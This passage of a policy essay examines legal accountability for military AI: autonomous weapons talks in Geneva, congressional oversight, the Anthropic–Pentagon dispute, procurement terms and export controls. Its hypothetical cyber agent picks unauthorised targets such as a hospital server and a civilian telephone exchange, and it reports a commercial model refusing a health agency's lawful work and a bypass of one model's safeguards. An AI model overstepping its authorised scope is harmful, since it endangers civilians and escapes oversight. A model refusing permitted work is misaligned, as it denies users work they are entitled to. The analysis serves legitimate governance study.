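Critics mostly reject the step from unpredictability to lack of control. No one can predict where each fragment of a mortar shell will land, yet an officer who fires mortars at a market is responsible for the deaths because he decided to fire, given what he knew about mortars and markets. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it unfair to hold a commander responsible for a machine's own choices. His objection is fair when the machine's choice is treated as the commander's, but much less persuasive when the commander is accused of sending a machine into a village without being able to foresee what it would attack.

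Another reply comes from the law of war. Under the protocol, an attack is indiscriminate if its effects cannot be limited as the law requires, so a commander who argues that no one could have known what the drone would hit comes close to admitting that the attack was unlawful. The commander can be held responsible for using the drone if it was predictable enough to use, and otherwise should not have launched it.

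These replies leave some cases unresolved. An unlawful attack is not automatically a crime, because prosecutors must usually prove a mental element too. Commanders also depend on others to tell them how predictable a weapon is, and an update may have changed the weapon since they read the test report. Suppose an engineer retrained the drone, a tester passed it, the commander relied on the test and the operator had ninety seconds to notice a mistake. Each may have acted reasonably, even though the attack killed the villagers. Knowledge of complex conventional weapons can be scattered in the same way, and human soldiers also make honest mistakes for which no one deserves blame. The difficulty is serious but narrower than Matthias claimed, because better testing, records and clearer duties can reduce it.

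### Why a machine is not a subordinate

The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes they failed to stop. The prosecution must prove that people under the commander's authority committed a crime, and that the commander had real power to prevent it or punish them. It must also prove that the commander knew of the crime, or under some courts' rules should have known, and failed to take reasonable measures. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, also requires the crime to have resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

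A drone does not fit the role of a subordinate in the doctrine of command responsibility. Liability starts with a subordinate's crime, and software cannot commit one because it has no intention or knowledge in the legal sense. A commander can switch a drone off or send it for repair, but neither is punishment. Treating the drone as a subordinate could help a commander who chose the weapon and ordered the attack, because the accusation would then be only of poor supervision. The doctrine still applies to the people who use the drone. If an operator deliberately uses it to attack a school and the commander knows but does nothing, both may be guilty.

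*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a system acting at machine speed may give its commander no warning before harm occurs. The paper cites the 2004 *Blaškić* appeal, in which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to convict superiors for negligence alone and required proof that information had put them on notice. The International Criminal Court's rule for military commanders is broader because it also covers what they should have known.

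Malik and colleagues also quote the tribunal's remark that knowing of any risk, "however low", is not enough. The judges were discussing a different form of liability, ordering a crime, for which they required awareness of a substantial likelihood that the crime would follow. That standard may be more useful to a prosecutor. If tests showed that the drone regularly mistook buses for troop carriers and the commander still ordered it onto a bus route, a court could focus on the order without treating the drone as a soldier.

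### What states agreed in Geneva

Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade discussing whether these rules are enough. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts that works by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, summarised the elements at a meeting the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, records his summary and several governments' reactions.

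The elements begin with a definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the same group, describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to the United Nations transcript of that day's session, the chair stated for the record before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intentions or its primary function. This suits general-purpose systems, which have no primary function. He also said that officers who identify a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves. If they specify only a category, such as tanks, and the system decides which ones to attack, the definition covers the system. It appears not to cover software that only lists targets for an officer to choose from.

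A July draft described in the ICRC's paper prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. It also called for autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but some delegations objected that these were not agreed legal terms. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before adoption, shows the chair adding an explanation of the terms and relaxing a related duty. He said the new text required only that the matter "can be understood", because understanding is difficult to ensure. His summary of the adopted elements says people must be able to understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) confirms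 that the final report restricts systems that cannot comply with international law.

The elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy said that humans may exercise it directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. On that reading, no one has to approve each strike. In the forest, the commander's limits on area and time, together with the operator's power to recall the drones, might be enough. Panama regretted that the final text left out some of the practical guidance on applying human judgement and control.

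France and the United States both said the group still had to settle when and how states should review modified systems. France also wanted more work on limiting a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Adaptive systems raise both questions, so the consensus is least useful for them, even though they need new guidance more than other weapons do.

Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, but the review conference, which ran from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November, did not open them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Instead, it gave the experts two years to work on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Anews reports that in 2028 they are to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, which could still be a binding protocol.

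Russia says that international humanitarian law already applies in full, that no one has made a convincing case for more restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It also believes autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. The United States likewise argues that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. In September, the United States asked for several more years of detailed work on how that law applies and for voluntary exchanges about national practice.

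The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not create a significant risk of violations, including against soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature. Austria, one of the leading supporters of a treaty, warns that many different national interpretations would undermine the law. The Geneva record supports this warning, since governments that accept existing law still disagree about what human control it requires. A non-binding document could partly clarify this, but a treaty would be needed to impose limits that existing law lacks, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

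Published counts of the states in favour range from 42 to 163 because they measure different things. In September 2025 a group of 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states by August 2026, including 66 parties to the convention. A month later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, which is a majority.

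For the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that expressed support for a treaty. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) rounds the figure to nearly 100, while LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) gives more than 100. These figures probably cover mostly the same states. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, in a UN General Assembly committee where every UN member has a vote. Voting for that resolution is a weaker commitment than declaring readiness to negotiate a treaty now. Under a consensus rule, none of these majorities can override a state that keeps objecting.

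### What Congress can learn about an agent's decisions

With no treaty, most of the practical supervision falls to national institutions. American law relies heavily on reports to Congress, and each reporting duty assumes that an official has made a decision that someone can describe.

Covert action is activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. Before a covert operation begins, the president must sign a written finding that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president must normally report the finding to the congressional intelligence committees before the operation starts, but in extraordinary circumstances may at first tell only eight senior members of Congress. The president must also report significant changes to an approved operation. The statute excludes traditional military activities,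 but the boundaries of that category are disputed.

Military cyber operations therefore usually follow different rules. Malik and colleagues write that the Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees within 48 hours of certain lethal or capture operations, but may report its cyber operations in quarterly briefings. They omit a provision that Congress added in 2017, now section 395 of Title 10. It requires written notice within 48 hours of sensitive military cyber operations, including some that carry a substantial risk of collateral effects or political retaliation. The Pentagon can still report routine operations in the quarterly briefing.

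In open conflict, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending armed forces into hostilities. The president must withdraw them after 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, unless Congress authorises the fighting.

Suppose the American military tells an AI agent to disable an enemy's air-defence network. The agent breaks into a maintenance contractor's email, hides its traffic behind a hospital's server in a neutral country, and shuts down a telephone exchange that serves both the air-defence radars and a city. Officials chose the network, but the agent selected the other three systems itself, perhaps within an hour.

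If this is a covert action, the president has reported the objective, and the use of the hospital may be a significant change that requires further notice. But the president cannot report a change that no official has noticed. Under section 395, a planner estimates the risk of collateral damage for the targets in the plan, and the telephone exchange was not among them. It is also unclear whether the agent carried out one operation or four. The War Powers Resolution may not apply, because it refers to armed forces and the agent is software. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to hostilities, partly because American forces faced little risk, and that argument would be easier to make for an operation without soldiers.

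These statutes can still work if the original authorisation describes what the agent may do while pursuing its goal. The authorisation could forbid the agent from affecting hospitals or neutral countries, require human approval before it affects civilian services, and treat a breach of these limits as a significant change. Congress would then have a decision to examine, though officials would need records that let them discover a breach in time to report it.

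### The double black box and the 72-hour proposal

Members of Congress who receive such a report may still struggle to assess it. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this the double black box. Secrecy hides national security decisions from the public and often from most legislators, and officials who base those decisions on an AI system may not understand how it reached its result. A committee can overcome secrecy by summoning a cleared official, but that official cannot explain reasoning that no one in the agency understands. Deeks has suggested that Congress could regulate high-risk national security AI much as it regulates covert action, by requiring senior officials to take responsibility for approving it.

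*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) adds that AI may weaken informal supervision. Soldiers and civil servants sometimes refuse unlawful orders or leak evidence of abuse, and whistleblowers exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. An AI system will not refuse orders or leak evidence unless someone designs it to. Operations may also finish before a court can stop them. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make government AI send updates to congressional committees automatically, which would help with intermediate targets that officials had missed. It would also create a new way for secrets to leak, and a committee could easily receive more messages than it can handle.

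Malik and colleagues propose a narrower duty. A government would notify a legislative committee with access to classified information within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber system. The duty would apply only to systems that can start operations without human approval of each one and may affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that officials had established who was responsible and assessed proportionality, and list the range of targets and the foreseeable collateral effects. The committee could question the reviewers in private and publish a redacted summary.

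They compare six oversight bodies and conclude that only the American intelligence committees could receive such a notice under current law, and only for covert action. Australia's committee may not review particular operations. Britain's may consider an operation only if, among other conditions, the prime minister agrees that it is no longer under way. They prefer the Canadian approach, under which a minister can block review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons and allow the review once the operation ends.

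They answer the secrecy objection by leaving the underlying evidence out of the notice, and they exempt defensive tools to avoid discouraging their use. That exemption could become a loophole, because a defensive agent may break into an attacker's computers to stop an intrusion. They also acknowledge that officials could avoid the duty by never making the internal finding that triggers it, so they want authorisation itself to trigger it.

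The notice must describe the range of targets when officials authorise the system, which is also difficult if the agent chooses its own targets. In the example, no one knew about the hospital or the telephone exchange at that point. Officials could write "all computers useful for reaching the air-defence network", which would meet the requirement but give the committee almost no information. The proposal would work better if it also required a second notice whenever the agent went beyond a specific list of permitted kinds of target. Even then, a notice 72 hours after authorisation may arrive after the operation is over, so it mainly helps with later accountability.

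### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that obey them, above all in government. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and break the law whenever that seems worth the risk. A henchman may still obey most laws most of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid the police. The case for the proposal is strongest in government because immunity rules often shield officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of liability deters them less.

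Developers would not have to translate each statute into computer code, since current models can already read and reason about law with some reliability. The article gives priority to core criminal and constitutional law rather than requiring agents to obey every law, and it would let an agent take some legal risk. Agents would have duties but no rights, so the article does not treat them as legal persons.

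An AI agent ordered to carry out an attack often lacks the facts needed to judge whether the attack is lawful, such as who is inside a building, and an enemy could feed it false evidence to make it refuse a lawful order. Lawyers may also disagree about what the law requires. An agent that always accepts the government's legal advice offers little protection when that advice is wrong, but one that overrules the advice puts its developer's view of the law above the decisions of elected officials. A government determined to break the law could also retrain the agent or buy one that does not refuse. *Law-Following AI* proposes requiring anyone who deploys an agent in a high-stakes setting to show first that it follows the law, but the strength of that check depends on the body that enforces it.

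A more modest version could draw on military law. Soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but are not expected to settle every disputed legal question before acting. An agent could follow the same rule and refer doubtful cases to a person. In the cyber operation, it would stop before using the hospital's server and ask for permission. The delay might cause the operation to fail, but an official would have to make a decision that Congress could later examine.

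## Buying a general-purpose model for defence

A ministry that buys a general-purpose model usually gets only a licence to use it, whereas an army that buys a truck can use it for thirty years without the manufacturer's permission. The model's developer may run it on its own servers, replace it with a newer version, forbid some uses and withdraw it when the contract ends. Advanced equipment already raises some of these problems. An air force depends on the maker of its fighter aircraft for software and spare parts, for example, though the maker seldom restricts which lawful missions the air force may fly.

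The developer's power depends largely on where the model runs. If staff send requests to the developer's servers, the developer can change the model or cut off access immediately. If the ministry keeps a copy on computers that it or a trusted contractor controls, the developer may have no technical means of interfering. The developer still has influence through the licence and the training that shaped how the model responds.

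### The limits on Claude

Both kinds of influence were at issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon has used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The usage policy for the Pentagon permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

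Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy that set those two limits, and it could not see the department's requests to Claude. While the limits were in force, the department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

There is little public evidence of what Claude did for the armed forces. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces a court order stating that in 2024 the Department of War began using Claude in connection with various military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed using AI tools in general, with people making the final decisions. Neither source supports a claim that Claude chose or attacked a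 particular target.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, extending the demand to other suppliers.

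Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept and threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it did not. He also mentioned using the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal papers are dated 3 March. On 4 March the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

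### What the designation statutes cover

The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from a 2010 act, passed when Congress feared that a globalised electronics industry would let hostile states hide malicious code or counterfeit parts in military systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across the government.

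| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible source of harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating covered technology |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings |
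| Main procedural checks | Consultation with procurement officials, an intelligence risk assessment required by regulation, and an explanation to Congress | A joint recommendation by senior officials, notice to the supplier with 30 days to reply unless urgency justifies delay, and notice to Congress |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

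Section 3252 is a poor fit for a supplier's open refusal. Its terms "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" describe someone working against the buyer, usually in secret, whereas a supplier that writes its limits into a contract has told the buyer about them.

Section 4713 is a closer case. It does not require an adversary, and "maliciously" qualifies only the introduction of an unwanted function, so a judge can read "otherwise manipulate" as covering conduct without malice. But judges interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and the items here, sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, are all things a customer would not knowingly accept.

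It also matters what the supplier allegedly manipulated. A contractual limit does not change the software. Training a model to refuse certain requests comes closer to what the statute covers, because the refusals are part of how the product works and may occur during an operation. Even then, a supplier that discloses the refusals before the sale has arguably described its product rather than manipulated it.

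### Two courts, two results

Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, and that stubborn bargaining does not make a supplier an adversary. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The department tested each new model and decided when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining ground was its distrust of the company.

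The department had skipped the statute's safeguards too. Its notices to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measure, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. The government's reasons also changed. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates.

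The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished the company without hearing from it first. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The ruling leaves the department free to end its contracts lawfully and buy from another supplier.

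The D.C. Circuit took a different view. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, weighing a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because of national security. The majority did not require malice, and it accepted that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

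The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin described what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She said the agency was using the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The episode shows that training can obstruct legitimate work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov.

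According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access after deployment. The majority also treated the department's failure to follow the required procedures as harmless. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer commentary critical of the ruling, adds that the judges found no causal connection between Anthropic's speech and the designation, which they attributed to the failed negotiations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read section 4713 as requiring malicious intent.

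Both rulings can stand because they interpret different statutes, although the judges drew opposite conclusions about why the government acted. The majority's reading leaves the limits of section 4713 unclear. Every general-purpose model is somewhat unpredictable, and every developer shapes its model through training, so those facts alone cannot distinguish a dangerous supplier from an ordinary one.

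On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported the government's opposition on 18 November in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The court had not yet decided at that point, and the section 4713 designation remained in force. Defence contractors should therefore look for Claude in their Pentagon work, including inside other companies' products, but according to Mondaq they need not remove it or certify its absence until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

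### Who should decide what the model may do

The government's best argument is that a private firm should not hold a veto over lawful operations. Voters can replace a president and Congress can stop funding a programme, but neither chooses a company's executives. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, objects on practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

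The term "lethal autonomous warfare" illustrates his point. Lethal autonomous weapons proved hard to define in Geneva, and a commander cannot wait for a supplier's lawyers to decide what the term covers. Michael also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time to request an exception. If so, the company would have had a say in individual operations.

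Anthropic argued that it was describing the limits of its product. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the company based its proposed restrictions on knowledge of how its models fail. On surveillance, the company objected that existing law lets an agency buy many separate records about a person but did not anticipate a model that could combine such records for millions of people. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

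A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The limits may therefore have had little immediate effect on its operations. But the department can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, so a supplier that agrees to all lawful uses also agrees to uses that officials have not yet approved.

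The veto argument is strongest against a contract that requires the supplier's permission during an operation. It is weaker against limits the supplier states before signing, because the buyer can reject them. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. If only one or two companies could supply a model that the armed forces needed, or if every supplier imposed the same limits, the companies would in effect be setting military policy. Congress could then decide openly whether to compel them to sell on the government's terms, a question the supply-chain statutes do not address.

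### What to put in the contract

A contract term that permits all lawful uses lets the ministry give the model new tasks without renegotiating, but the ministry may lose suppliers that refuse to sign, along with their warnings about tasks their models do badly. The model may also still refuse lawful tasks. The commercial version of Claude refused some of the disease-control agency's prompts, although the agency's work was lawful. A list of permitted tasks gives testers something definite to check, but adding a task may then require a contract amendment during a war.

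Advance notice of updates gives the ministry time to repeat its tests before a new version enters service. It can also delay an urgent security repair, so the contract needs an exception for emergencies. The notice should include test results and a description of the change. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and instead trains a new model to replace the old one, so the ministry would learn little about how the replacement behaves from a bare announcement.

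If a defence ministry uses a frozen version of a model, the supplier cannot change the model while soldiers depend on it. The Pentagon had much of this protection with Claude Gov, because deployed copies did not change by themselves. However, the ministry forgoes improvements, and attackers have longer to study the model's weaknesses. A frozen model also keeps any unwanted tendencies it acquired in training.

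Access for testing lets the ministry look for such tendencies before it relies on the model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers could already test Claude with prompts resembling real work, without Anthropic's supervision. Deeper access, to the weights or training records, could reveal more, but suppliers will charge for it or refuse because those are their most valuable secrets. Testers also need scarce skills, and a supplier that can see realistic test cases may learn about military plans from them.

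Continuity terms require the supplier to keep the model available for a fixed period after either side ends the contract. They give the ministry time to switch, but it must pay for a service it no longer wants and perhaps for a second supplier held in reserve. A copy of the weights held by a trusted third party would protect against the supplier's collapse, but it would also be another target for thieves. Such terms cannot protect users if their own government cuts off access. After Trump's announcement, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible.

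Logs of requests, responses and model versions help investigators reconstruct a failure. They are also a detailed record of secret work, which an enemy would like to steal. If only the ministry can read them, the supplier cannot spot misuse or diagnose faults. Claude Gov's monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. This protected secrecy and left any checking to the department.

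Finally, the contract must specify who pays when the model fails. A supplier that promises to cover losses has a reason to test carefully, but it will raise the price and exclude uses it considers unsafe. A supplier forced to permit every lawful use will resist guaranteeing all of them. If the ministry accepts the risk instead, it gets more freedom to use the model and perhaps more bidders, but has less recourse after an accident. The contract should also name the responsible company, because when a model is supplied through another firm's platform, as Anthropic's Claude Gov was, the fault could lie with either firm.

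### The government's proposed terms

The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, proposed a standard AI clause in March 2026. The clause would give agencies a licence for any lawful government purpose and bar models from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies. It would also restrict training on government data and make the contractor responsible for the model developer's compliance. Agencies would gain uniform rights and a single company to pursue if something goes wrong. However, a contractor that only resells a model may have little control over its developer.

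The ban on refusals would be hard to apply to an agent designed to refuse illegal orders. The developer would say that the agent was following the law when it refused, while the agency might say that it was applying company policy. A workable clause would let an authorised official decide doubtful requests without the supplier's approval.

Congress dealt with a different risk in section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. It directs the Pentagon to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys, including model weights and training data, and to apply it to contractors. The framework must address threats such as theft, tampering, poisoned training data and company insiders. These threats are close to what Congress feared in 2010. The framework targets a supplier's security practices, so nobody has to judge the supplier's loyalty. The rules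 will raise costs, which large developers can absorb more easily than small ones, so the Pentagon may have fewer alternatives when it dislikes one company's terms.

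## Controlling who may use a model abroad

A developer that supplies a model to its own government will usually want foreign customers too, and selling to them raises export control questions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. Breaking these rules can lead to heavy fines or prison, so companies normally answer the legal questions before they ship anything.

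### The export lawyer's questions

Suppose an American developer wants to let an engineering firm in Singapore use its general-purpose model. The weights would stay on the developer's servers in Virginia, and the firm's staff would send requests over the internet and read the replies.

The developer's lawyer first asks what the item is. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, covers all items in the United States and all American-origin items anywhere. Items include software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. Published software and information fall outside the regulations. This developer keeps its weights and code secret, so they are probably covered. It is less clear whether the ability to send questions to the model is an item.

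Next, the lawyer looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Items that fall under the regulations but are not on the list usually need a licence only if the destination, the recipient or the use is restricted. BIS can list an item temporarily while it decides on a permanent classification.

There must also be an export. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, exports include sending an item out of the country "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code (the human-readable version of a program) to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. *Deemed Export*, a guide from the Californian research laboratory SLAC, explains that staff can release technology by talking about it, giving hands-on training or showing someone plans that reveal it. An American engineer who discusses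 controlled designs with an Indian colleague in Ohio may therefore need a licence for India.

The lawyer then checks who will receive the item. The Commerce Department publishes the names of restricted parties and sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Many of the strictest controls apply to this group.

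The last check is on how the item will be used. An unlisted item can still need a licence if the exporter knows, for example, that it will help someone build weapons of mass destruction. "Knowledge" includes being aware that this is highly probable. BIS can also identify a risk itself and tell a company, in an is-informed letter, that a particular export needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It does not publish the letters, but a public rule often follows.

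Until 2026 the lawyer would probably have advised that the Singapore firm could use the model without a licence. No restricted party was involved, the work was harmless, and BIS had long held that remote use of software on someone else's computer was not an export.

### Why a list suits chips better than capabilities

BIS measures AI chips by total processing performance, or TPP. In simplified form, this is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,840. This figure is fixed, and an official can calculate it from the chip's data sheet.

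A stable measure also lets the government change its policy without changing its definitions. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved exports of certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. The rule limits total shipments of a product there to half the volume sold for use in the United States. It also requires the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS could not base the remote-access condition on the chip's specification, because a chip's users can change while its specification stays the same.

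No data sheet lists what a general-purpose model can do. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, a bank can use it to repair its systems and an intruder can use it to break into them. A list entry for "models capable of serious cyberattacks" would need an agreed test, and a model's score could change with its instructions, tools and safeguards. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) doubts that a system built to control things can govern capabilities. When BIS first tried to put AI models on the list, it avoided the problem by counting the calculations used to train them.

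### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued this rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in its last days in January 2025. Besides controls on chips, it created a list entry for the weights of closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. According to a summary on Mondaq, the entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that BIS believed no existing model met. Exports to every destination would have needed a licence, with an exception for companies from favoured countries. Elsewhere, officials would have refused licences by default.

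The count included later training such as fine-tuning, so a developer could not avoid the rule by stopping just short of the threshold and finishing the training later. The rule did not cover published weights, since they were already available to everyone. It also excluded closed models that had used less training than the most heavily trained published model. The last exclusion was for closed models built on published weights, if the extra training came to no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.

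Suppose somebody publishes a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and a company trains it further on its own data and keeps the result secret. The limit on the further training is 5 × 10²⁵ operations, because 10% of the original training is higher than 10²⁵. If the company adds 4 × 10²⁵ operations, or 8%, its model stays outside the control even though the total training is more than five times the 10²⁶ threshold.

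| What the company does to the published model | Counted training it adds | Does the control apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains it further on company data | 4 × 10²⁵ operations (8%) | No |
| Trains it for longer | 6 × 10²⁵ operations (12%) | Yes, unless someone has published a model with more training |
| Connects it to software that operates computer networks | None | No |
| Rewrites its instructions so that it looks for ways into those networks | None | No |

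The last two changes may matter more to a security official than the first two, because they equip the model to break into networks. The rule controlled weights, and it would be unfair to expect it to cover tools or instructions, which it was never meant to regulate. Even so, if AI systems help engineers find more efficient ways to train, a successor could be more capable than a controlled model and still fall below the threshold. The exclusions also gave foreign developers some influence over the American control, because a Chinese company that published a heavily trained model would have exempted every American closed model with less training.

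The rule usefully gave developers a number to check before exporting weights, but nobody ever had to apply it. BIS gave exporters 120 days before most of the duties began. Shortly before that period ended in May 2025, the Trump administration told enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised to rescind it formally, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The formal rescission took another 18 months. In the meantime, the entry for model weights stayed in the regulations but was not enforced. When Commerce decided to restrict two models urgently in June 2026, it used a different power.

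### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. A week earlier, the president had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing of advanced models before release.

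The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign employees at its American offices. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes.

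Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

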